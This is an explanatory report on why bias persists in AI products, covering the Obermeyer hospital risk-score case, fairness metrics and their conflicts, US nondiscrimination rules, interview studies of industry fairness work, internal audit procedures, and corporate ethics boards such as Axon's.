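# Why bias persists in AI products: oversight failures and the means of accountability

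## What bias and oversight mean: the example of a hospital risk score

An AI product is biased if it systematically treats or serves groups of people differently in ways that its purpose does not justify. Several kinds of oversight are meant to find such bias. Companies review their own products and publish documents about them, outsiders test and audit them, people sue, and some governments require a written assessment before anyone uses a system. Biased products still get past these checks. A risk score that US hospitals used in the 2010s is a useful first example because researchers obtained its input data, the scores it produced, the quantity its makers had built it to predict, and data on the patients' later health.

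By 2019, many large US health systems ran "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Because this care is expensive, hospitals bought software to rank their patients, assuming that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science* in October 2019, examined one of the largest. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

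### How the score ranked Black patients too low

The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developer (the organisation that builds a system, here a commercial company) deliberately left out race. The tool predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The deployer (the organisation that uses a system on people, here a hospital) acted on patients' ranking by predicted spending. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th, the hospital sent their doctor background data and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

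Hospitals wanted to know who needed care, but no database records need directly. The developer instead forecast spending as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Spending is a tempting proxy for illness because insurers record it to the dollar and sicker people cost more on average.

Spending depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. The paper points instead to transport, inflexible jobs, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors took up noticeably more of the preventive care they were offered.

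Black patients get less care for a given illness, so their claims show lower costs. The model correctly predicts that their costs will stay lower, and the hospital reads the low prediction as good health. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the inputs included past spending, which already reflected the difference in care. Statisticians call this kind of error label bias, where the label is the quantity a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) treats the hospital score as a well-known case of it.

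### What the researchers found, and what a new target changed

Outside researchers can rarely do this kind of work, because developers keep commercial algorithms secret. Obermeyer's team got its data from a deployer, a large academic hospital that used the tool. The hospital supplied scores, claims, medical records and self-reported race for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

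At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where entry to the programme became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many places in the programme Black patients lost because of this. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure describes an ideal correction that no working algorithm achieved.

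The retraining experiments give a more practical idea of what a developer could do. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Target of prediction | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
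|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicts illness rather than cost is better at finding ill patients and somewhat worse at finding expensive ones, and the Black share of the top group nearly doubles. The choice of target, which can look like a technical detail at the start of a project, affected who got help far more than it affected how well the models predicted.

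After the researchers contacted the developer, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's target, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

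### Why ordinary tests did not catch it

A standard check on a risk score is calibration, which means that people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If R is the score, Y the outcome and E an average, an unbiased score satisfies E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. The hospital score passes this check when Y is the next year's spending. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores it averaged $35,541 and $34,059. The score fails badly when Y is the number of chronic illnesses.

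Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the familiar point that an algorithm can be accurate on average while discriminating against particular groups. The hospital score's bias was harder to detect because the score predicted cost accurately for each group separately. A tester who broke the results down by race, as good practice recommends, would still have found nothing wrong if the test measured cost.

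In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted spending. This outside evaluation came three years before the *Science* paper, but it relied on the same assumption as the developer.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The developer had excluded race, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients. US lawyers use the term disparate impact when a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Disparate impact can also occur without software. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, in which the plaintiffs argued that an insurance plan had a disparate impact on people with HIV because it made members use mail-order pharmacies. People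 have long disagreed about whether unintended effects should create legal liability.

Employers and auditors conventionally measure such effects with an impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) attributes the rule to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

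Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 60/120 = 0.5 for men and 30/80 = 0.375 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, which is under 0.8, so the rule flags the tool.

That flag is weak evidence of bias. Two more successful women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8 and removed it, and with groups this small, a gap at least as wide would occur about 8% of the time even if the tool favoured neither sex. If the tool instead assessed 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with selection rates of 0.50 and 0.41, the ratio would be 0.82 and the tool would pass, even though 900 fewer women than men would advance and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

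A bigger problem than sample size is that an impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool predicts anything useful or selects the right people. A lottery would have a ratio close to 1. In the hospital case, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The score therefore selected Black patients at about 1.6 times the White rate, and the impact ratio for *White* patients was about 0.63. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule mechanically would have reported possible bias against White patients. But Black patients in the sample had 1.9 active illnesses on average, against 1.2 for White patients, so a ranking by need would have selected them even more often. Detecting the bias required comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score.

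### Who could have caught the fault

The developer was in the best position to catch the bias, because it chose the target and, as its later replication shows, could run the decisive comparison on its own data. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would carry over into a cost-based score, and that compliance staff may not have known enough about fairness metrics to check. This is conjecture, and ignorance is at best part of the explanation, since researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The developer needed someone whose job was to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and who had the authority to get it changed.

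The hospital, as the buyer, held every record that the study used, but it had no reason to doubt the product and perhaps no analysts with time to check it. Its doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the bias, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a random draw among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and that picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors' small effect is not very surprising, because a doctor sees patients one at a time and cannot see whom the ranking left out.

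An auditor would have needed both access to scores linked to medical records and a standard that referred to health. The actuaries' evaluation shows that access alone would not have been enough. Methods for checking the target itself have since appeared. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests one, AEquity, on the hospital score problem. Someone still has to propose candidate targets, but the paper reports that AEquity can identify the least biased of several using the records of about a thousand patients.

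A regulator needed a rule that covered such tools, the power to demand the records, and staff able to analyse them. A court could act only if someone sued, which may have been the least likely of all, because a patient whom the hospital never invited into a programme had little reason to suspect that a score existed. A patient who did find out would have had to argue from the score's effects, without evidence of intent. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private individuals have not been able to bring such claims under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

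Knowing about a fault is also different from having to answer for it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. By that definition, nobody held the developer of the hospital score accountable. The researchers could ask questions and publish the answers, but they could not impose consequences. The company cooperated voluntarily, and the researchers worked with it unpaid. They acknowledge in their paper that other developers might not behave the same way.

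The case also includes both main kinds of check. An internal review is a check on a product by staff or advisers of the company that makes it. The developer's replication was an internal review. It used far more data than the outsiders had, and the company running it could change the product, but it happened only after outsiders had pointed to the problem. An external audit is a check against a stated standard by someone outside the organisation, with or without its cooperation. The *Science* study comes close to this, since it did not involve the developer, though it needed the hospital's cooperation.

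Either kind of check describes a system on a particular date. Facchini gave a commercial language model the same investment decisions twice, a year apart and under the same name, and found a significantly different pattern of bias the second time. A deployer that buys such a model is accountable for its decisions, but the developer controls when the model changes.

### The US rule on patient care decision tools

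A US rule is now aimed at tools like the hospital score. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new regulation under Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024). One provision, § 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools".

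The term "patient care decision support tool" covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including tools that assess health status or determine eligibility, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. The law firm Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that even a triage flowchart counts. A score used to pick patients for extra care would very probably qualify. Plenty of other hospital software does not, according to *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group.

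Hospitals and other users of such tools had to comply by 1 May 2025. By then it was unclear whether HHS meant to enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* attributed this to changed policy priorities, the removal of compliance guidance from the web and a large reorganisation of the department. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS confirmed in the Federal Register that the other provisions, including § 92.210, "remain in force".

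A change to a related law may matter more in practice. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. It argued that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination and that the old rules pushed hospitals towards racial balancing, but it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. NHeLP had objected to a similar step by the Justice Department, arguing that discriminatory effects in health care become harder to find and remedy without disparate-impact rules. In October, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, examined the consequences for racial disparities.

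According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, the July change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal § 92.210. But the change followed a presidential order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A department under that order seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over a tool that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients, as the risk score did.

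Even with vigorous enforcement, the rule fits the case imperfectly. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars users from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and then to deal with the risk from each one. The hospital score would have qualified because its inputs included age and sex. But race was not an input, so a hospital could have checked the score for bias by age and sex without ever comparing how ill its Black and White patients were. The general ban would still have applied to the result. These duties fall on the organisations that use a tool in care. A software company that receives no federal health money has no duties under § 92.210, even if it chose the target.

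## Why product teams leave bias unfixed

The developer of the hospital risk score could have found the bias in its own data, but it looked only after outsiders told it where. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI products to learn why companies so often skip such checks, or run them and change nothing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 of these studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

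### One product, from purpose to monitoring

A company might sell landlords a score for rental applicants. Landlords want tenants who pay, and the company has records of eviction filings, so its product manager decides that the score will predict whether a landlord will file to evict the applicant within two years. A filing is a proxy for missed rent, as spending was a proxy in the hospital case. Some landlords file as soon as the rent is late, and others wait for months. If landlords who file quickly own more of the housing in Black neighbourhoods, Black tenants will look riskier than White tenants who pay equally well. A data scientist who joins the team later might notice this. But by then the target is in the project plan, the sales staff have described it to customers, and nobody has asked her to question it.

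Next, the engineers assemble the data. One of them wants to check whether filings track missed rent equally well for Black and White tenants, but the company has never recorded anyone's race, and its lawyers don't want it to start. A fairness adviser from another department gets one week for testing. She can check only whether the score predicts filings equally well for men and women and for younger and older applicants, and it does. She writes that the team should look into race before release. The head of product, who has promised a launch date, is free to ignore her, and a lawyer suggests that next time she phone instead of putting her concerns in writing.

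After release, the landlords know which tenants paid, but their contracts don't require them to share those records, and nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have paid. Applicants who complain reach a support desk that has no procedure for complaints about bias. A year later the company lays off the adviser, and the engineer who takes over the score doesn't know that anyone raised the question.

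Nobody described here wants a biased product. There is some evidence from companies for each of the obstacles to fixing bias, though it is stronger for some than for others.

### Deadlines and features come first

A customer can see a missing feature or a late delivery, but usually can't see bias. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Sixteen left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. Six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. Sixteen also put product features ahead of fairness, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A senior data science manager said fairness would lose out unless it was explicitly a product requirement.

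Performance targets have a similar effect. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Several interviewees had to justify bias analyses by predicting improvements in the company's key performance indicators, the numbers managers use to judge a product. A fix for a small group of users may not improve those numbers. Staff then had to argue, without figures, that the fix would serve particular groups of users better and so benefit the company. If that argument failed, the company could drop the work.

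Even when a company allows a bias test, the product team usually sets the timetable. Deng and colleagues describe superficial evaluations by staff who had no time for more, and managers who resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have specialist staff. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry. They call the result "satisficing", which means settling for an evaluation that is good enough under the circumstances.

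Competition between companies probably adds to the pressure, but the evidence is thin. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, ethical review remained formally in place but lost influence over decisions as rivals sped up. The argument is based on governance documents, public statements and reports. These can show that a company released a product quickly or that staff objected, but not that a particular review would have gone differently without a competitor. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, heard similar complaints about speed, but interviewed only nine practitioners.

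### Advisers who cannot stop a release

Fairness work began largely as a voluntary effort by employees who cared about it. In the first systematic study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 more. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of that period, teams mostly reacted to outside reports of bias, and some developers found problems by chance.

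Companies then hired specialists, but often without giving them power over products. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), Rakova and colleagues (2021) identified two obstacles: weak decision-making structures that left nobody accountable for results, and haphazard choices of projects. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers had to rely on personal influence because they lacked formal authority. Workers who pressed a concern could face considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

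Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who were doing AI ethics work at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. These workers had some success in making review procedures and technical tools routine, but less in changing products, because the products belonged to other teams. Their best arguments were that a regulator would require a change or that the change would improve quality. The adviser in the rental example could use the first argument if a law required a test by race, and the second if landlords complained about bad predictions, but otherwise she would have little leverage.

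### Responsibility divided between companies

The rental company might build its score on a general-purpose model from a larger firm. Deng and colleagues report that developers of such models may have no access to data from real users, while the companies building on them can't see many of the design decisions behind them. A firm that wants to audit its system for bias may need sensitive data that another organisation holds. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" from Cobbe and colleagues (2023) for the point beyond which a company can't see who decided what.

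Consultants and business software vendors told Andrus and colleagues much the same. Some had to recommend changes without seeing the client's data. One worked around this by drawing causal diagrams with the client's employees to identify where discrimination could enter the system.

Large companies also divide the work among teams. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) drew on interviews with 25 practitioners at one multinational, where some teams built particular products and others provided resources or oversight across many. A central team can develop expertise that no single product could fund, but it may hear about a product only after the target and data are set.

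### Missing data on race

A company can't compare outcomes by race without knowing people's race. Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed called access to demographic data a significant barrier. A product manager at a social media company said of bias assessments that "people ask, 'Where's race?'" Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had age and gender, but few had race, except in employment, health care and some financial services.

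Privacy law is part of the reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives race, but not age or gender, extra protection as a "special" category of data. It doesn't forbid all collection of racial data for bias testing, but legal teams, even in the United States, often preferred to avoid the risk. They also feared how the public would react if a company with a poor record on privacy began asking users about their race.

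These fears have some basis. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, users generally said no because they suspected the company would use the information to decide what to show them. Andrus and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend simply making collection easier.

US lenders have a partial way around the problem. The law requires them to collect demographic data for mortgages but nearly bars them from collecting it for other credit products. For those, some lenders estimate race from surname and address. A separate compliance team tests each finished model against the estimates and sends it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see the data, which protects privacy and makes the test harder to game but leaves them unsure what went wrong.

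### Findings that could end up in court

Suppose the rental company did obtain the data and found a large gap. A written report would help engineers fix the score, but it would also help a rejected applicant's lawyer prove that the company knew about the gap. One manager told Andrus and colleagues that lawyers weigh the benefits of testing against the danger of the results "becoming scooped up in some sort of litigation". The danger is greatest when a company tests without a plan to fix what it finds. Interviewees said that it was often easier not to collect the data at all, especially in less regulated industries.

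Fixing the bias also carries a legal risk. US discrimination law encourages employers to look for a "less discriminatory alternative", a different method that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because the results would have favoured White candidates. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) gives uncertainty after *Ricci* and the threat of reverse discrimination suits as reasons employers may not look for alternatives. The US government has recently retreated from disparate-impact liability, which may make a damaging report less risky for companies but also gives them less reason to commission one.

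The evidence here is mostly product staff's accounts of what worries their lawyers. It establishes that the fear affects decisions, but interviews with product staff can't show how often a company's own bias test has caused it to lose a case.

### Specialists leave and the knowledge goes with them

Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Policy and design posts are scarce and often insecure, and people burn out because they do this work on top of their formal jobs. Frimpong lists the departures of prominent ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI.

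Losing a specialist does more damage if nobody has written anything down. Ten of the 26 practitioners in Boufaied and colleagues' study said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one explained that everything passed through internal meetings. A company like this that lays off the person who would test the next version can also lose its only record of earlier problems. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and measuring the effect would require comparing the same products before and after the cuts.

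### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews are good at showing how a decision gets made. An outsider with full access to the rental score could measure its bias and still not learn that a lawyer had discouraged a written report. When people in different jobs, companies and countries describe the same obstacle over several years, that obstacle is very likely real.

These studies are much weaker evidence of how common each obstacle is and how much bias it causes. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three observed people at work (a method called contextual inquiry), and only two ran controlled experiments. The figure of "more than 120" counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't show that three quarters of companies have it. Fairness specialists also have an interest in saying that fairness needs more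 staff, and researchers have heard much less from the executives and lawyers who turn the specialists down. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry unusually well but also have a stake in its reputation.

What studies find about fairness testing can depend heavily on whom they interview. Deng and colleagues found real progress since 2023: more dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and wider use of software to run them. Yet 12 of the 26 participants in Boufaied and colleagues' study reported little or no fairness evaluation. Some of the encouraging studies interviewed fairness specialists, whereas Boufaied's team deliberately left the word "fairness" out of its recruitment messages. One of the team's participants had never heard the term used in this way, and another thought that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Both sets of findings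 may be accurate, since specialists at some companies could be testing seriously while many ordinary developers are not.

The review covers papers published up to August 2025, and most of them concern older predictive systems. Much less is known about how the companies building the most advanced models handle bias internally.

### An audit procedure for use inside a company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure to catch such problems before release. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies keep detailed records of how they design and check their products. A dedicated team of employees audits the product while colleagues are still building it, and judges it against the company's published principles. The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and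 reflection (SMACTR). The paper follows an invented consultancy as it audits a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm before they do much with the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A mistake by the photo booth spoils someone's picture, while one by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

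Mapping establishes who made which decisions. The auditors interview engineers and managers, list the people involved, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", an engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a design could fail. The photo booth, for example, may not work for autistic people or for people from cultures where smiling isn't expected in formal photographs.

The auditors then collect the product's documents, including descriptions of the model and its data, and check them for gaps. They can require the product team to write whatever is missing. They find that 78% of the faces in the photo booth's training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

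The auditors first test for the failures that ranked highest, using inputs chosen to provoke them, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They also compile a "design history file" so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth can go ahead after the team retrains it on more varied faces and makes some changes to the product, such as asking permission before the automatic camera switches on, but the company may have to cancel the child abuse tool.

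In the rental company, the team could have asked during scoping whether eviction filings were a sensible target. Mapping would have shown who chose them, and the history file would still have been there after the adviser's job ended. The procedure therefore deals quite well with late involvement, confused responsibility inside the company and lost knowledge. It does little about missing data on race or records that belong to customers. It also gives auditors no veto, since their findings only "inform" the decision to abandon a product, which managers still make. Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", so it is hard to persuade someone with a launch date to adopt it, and it produces the kind of paper trail that worries lawyers.

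The worked examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the procedure but don't test it. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that in other industries such audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. It also leaves open how close to equal a product's performance must be across groups, which no procedure can settle by itself.

### When fairness criteria conflict

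Even without bad incentives, teams may leave bias unfixed because they can't agree on what it is. Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, points out that people dispute what fairness means, that nobody can observe it directly, and that improving a system by one definition may harm some of the people it affects. Generative AI makes measurement even harder, because a chatbot can produce endless different answers and it is often unclear which groups an answer affects.

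Some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for flats, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would pay reliably. The score used to predict who will pay makes some mistakes in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay reliably | 80 | 50 |
| Reliable payers approved | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Would fall behind | 20 | 50 |
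| Late payers approved | 8 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total approved | 80 | 50 |
| Share of approved applicants who pay | 72/80 = 90% | 45/50 = 90% |

The score is fair by two reasonable standards. Reliable payers have a 90% chance of approval in either group, and 90% of approved tenants in either group pay reliably, so a landlord can rely on approval equally for both. But a late payer from group A is four times as likely to be approved as one from group B. The score also fails the four-fifths rule, because group B's impact ratio is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625.

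Closing one of these gaps opens another. If the company approves only two late payers from group A, the approval rate for that group's late payers falls to 10%, the same as in group B. But then 72 of the 74 approved tenants in group A pay, or 97%, against 90% in group B. If the company instead approves 80 people from each group, at least 30 of those from group B will fall behind, so at most 62.5% of group B's approved tenants will pay.

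Better engineering can reduce these gaps, but can't remove the conflict while the score still approves some late payers. Let p be the share of a group who would pay, T the share of payers approved, F the share of late payers approved, and V the share of approved applicants who pay. Then

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × T

Consider a score that approves 90% of the people who would pay on time, and 90% of the people it approves do pay on time. In a group where 80% pay on time, this score approves 40% of the late payers. In a group where 50% pay on time, it approves 10% of them. Whenever two groups pay on time at different rates but the score has the same two accuracy figures for both, it must approve different shares of their late payers, unless it approves no late payers. Boufaied and colleagues cite the best-known real case, COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.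 If its predictions are equally reliable for Black and White defendants, its error rates for the two groups can't be equal.

So some disparities will remain even if a company has excellent incentives, and someone has to choose which to accept. But the calculation treats the 80 and the 50 as facts. If the company counted eviction filings instead of missed rent, part of the difference between the groups could come from landlords' decisions about when to file. Similarly, Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that developers measure accuracy against an outcome they chose, which may be a poor stand-in for the real one. In the hospital case, predicting a better target reduced the bias and identified more of the sick patients.

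The conflict also can't explain why so many teams never measure bias. Only two of the 26 participants in Boufaied and colleagues' study named unclear definitions as an obstacle to checking fairness, while ten named problems with data. Eleven used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy in place of a fairness test, though some of them might have run into the conflict if they had looked harder.

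When teams do measure bias, having many metrics to choose from can give them an excuse not to fix it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked.

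## Review boards at Axon, Google, Microsoft and Meta

A product team can easily choose a fairness metric that makes its product look good when nobody outside the team has to accept the choice. Some large companies have assigned review to a separate body. Axon, which makes the Taser and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, recruited an outside board. Google announced an outside council, dissolved it before it met, and relied on committees of its own staff. Microsoft has a central office that examines its riskiest projects. Meta's staff used to assess the risks of new features, but in 2025 the company began moving most of that work to software.

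| | Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Google's internal committees | Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team | Meta's product risk review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review | Outside experts; Axon chose the first ones | Staff and executives | Staff | Staff and, increasingly, software |
| What they see | Products that Axon brings them | Projects that may conflict with Google's AI principles | Projects that meet any of three criteria | New features and changes to old ones |
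| Power over a release | Advice only | Can turn a project down | Guidance; Microsoft has turned projects down | Requirements to meet before launch |
| What the public sees | The board's reports, but nothing on unreleased products | Selected examples | Totals and selected cases | General descriptions |
| If management disagrees | Management decides; members can resign and say why | Management decides | Management decides | Management decides |

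### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon set up its board in 2018. In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the eleven members, who came from AI, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy, described how they worked. Most of the civil rights and racial justice advocates Axon invited had declined to join. A coalition of 42 groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, had written to the new board that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable, and that a review would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

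Members of Axon's review board could earn up to $15,000 a year. They signed agreements that let them discuss a product publicly only after Axon had announced it. In return, they could send detailed questions to engineers and, by their own account, always got answers. Axon promised to tell them about the training data, inputs and possible biases of its algorithms. It also promised to consult them before launching anything that raised ethical concerns, though it did not promise to take their advice.

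The board spent more time on face recognition than on anything else. Members discussed three uses they expected to be fairly uncontroversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three proved harder than they looked. A driver may not feel free to refuse when a police officer asks for consent. Most open arrest warrants in the United States are for minor offences, and there are large racial disparities in who has one.

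The board also objected to claims that a system is "99% accurate". Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watch list, and the software is right about 99% of the people on the list and 99% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 people on the list and about 100 who aren't, so roughly nine alerts in ten will be wrong. If the rate of false alarms is 0.5% for White people and 2% for Black people, a Black passer-by who isn't on the list is four times as likely to be flagged as a White one. The board therefore preferred to discuss false positives (alerts for the wrong person) and false negatives (missed matches) separately, and to consider both under the conditions in which officers actually use cameras.

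Members of Axon's advisory board concluded that face matching worked less well on people of colour, women and young people. They advised the company to keep it off body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and performed equally well across groups. Axon agreed, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. The company gave up a possible product, partly because of bias, but had not already built one. It had told the board that nobody at Axon was then working on face matching.

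### The resignations over armed drones

In May 2022 Axon's review board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with live-streaming surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated that use.

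Nine of the twelve members resigned four days later. They explained why in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board. Axon had rejected their advice before, and they had accepted that they were only advisers, but this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

Axon then halted the plan. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said in a statement it was "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). The public resignations apparently stopped the plan after the vote had failed to, though perhaps only for a while. When the former members later published their reasons for opposing the drone, the Policing Project said Axon was still pushing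 ahead with the idea. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company bought Sky-Hero, a maker of military drones, that year.

Board members can also resign only once. In 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Its membership arguably answers the civil rights groups' complaint about who was missing from the old board. But according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council looks at only "a limited number of early stage products per year".

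### Axon returns to face recognition

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The software compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Officers on patrol did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later.

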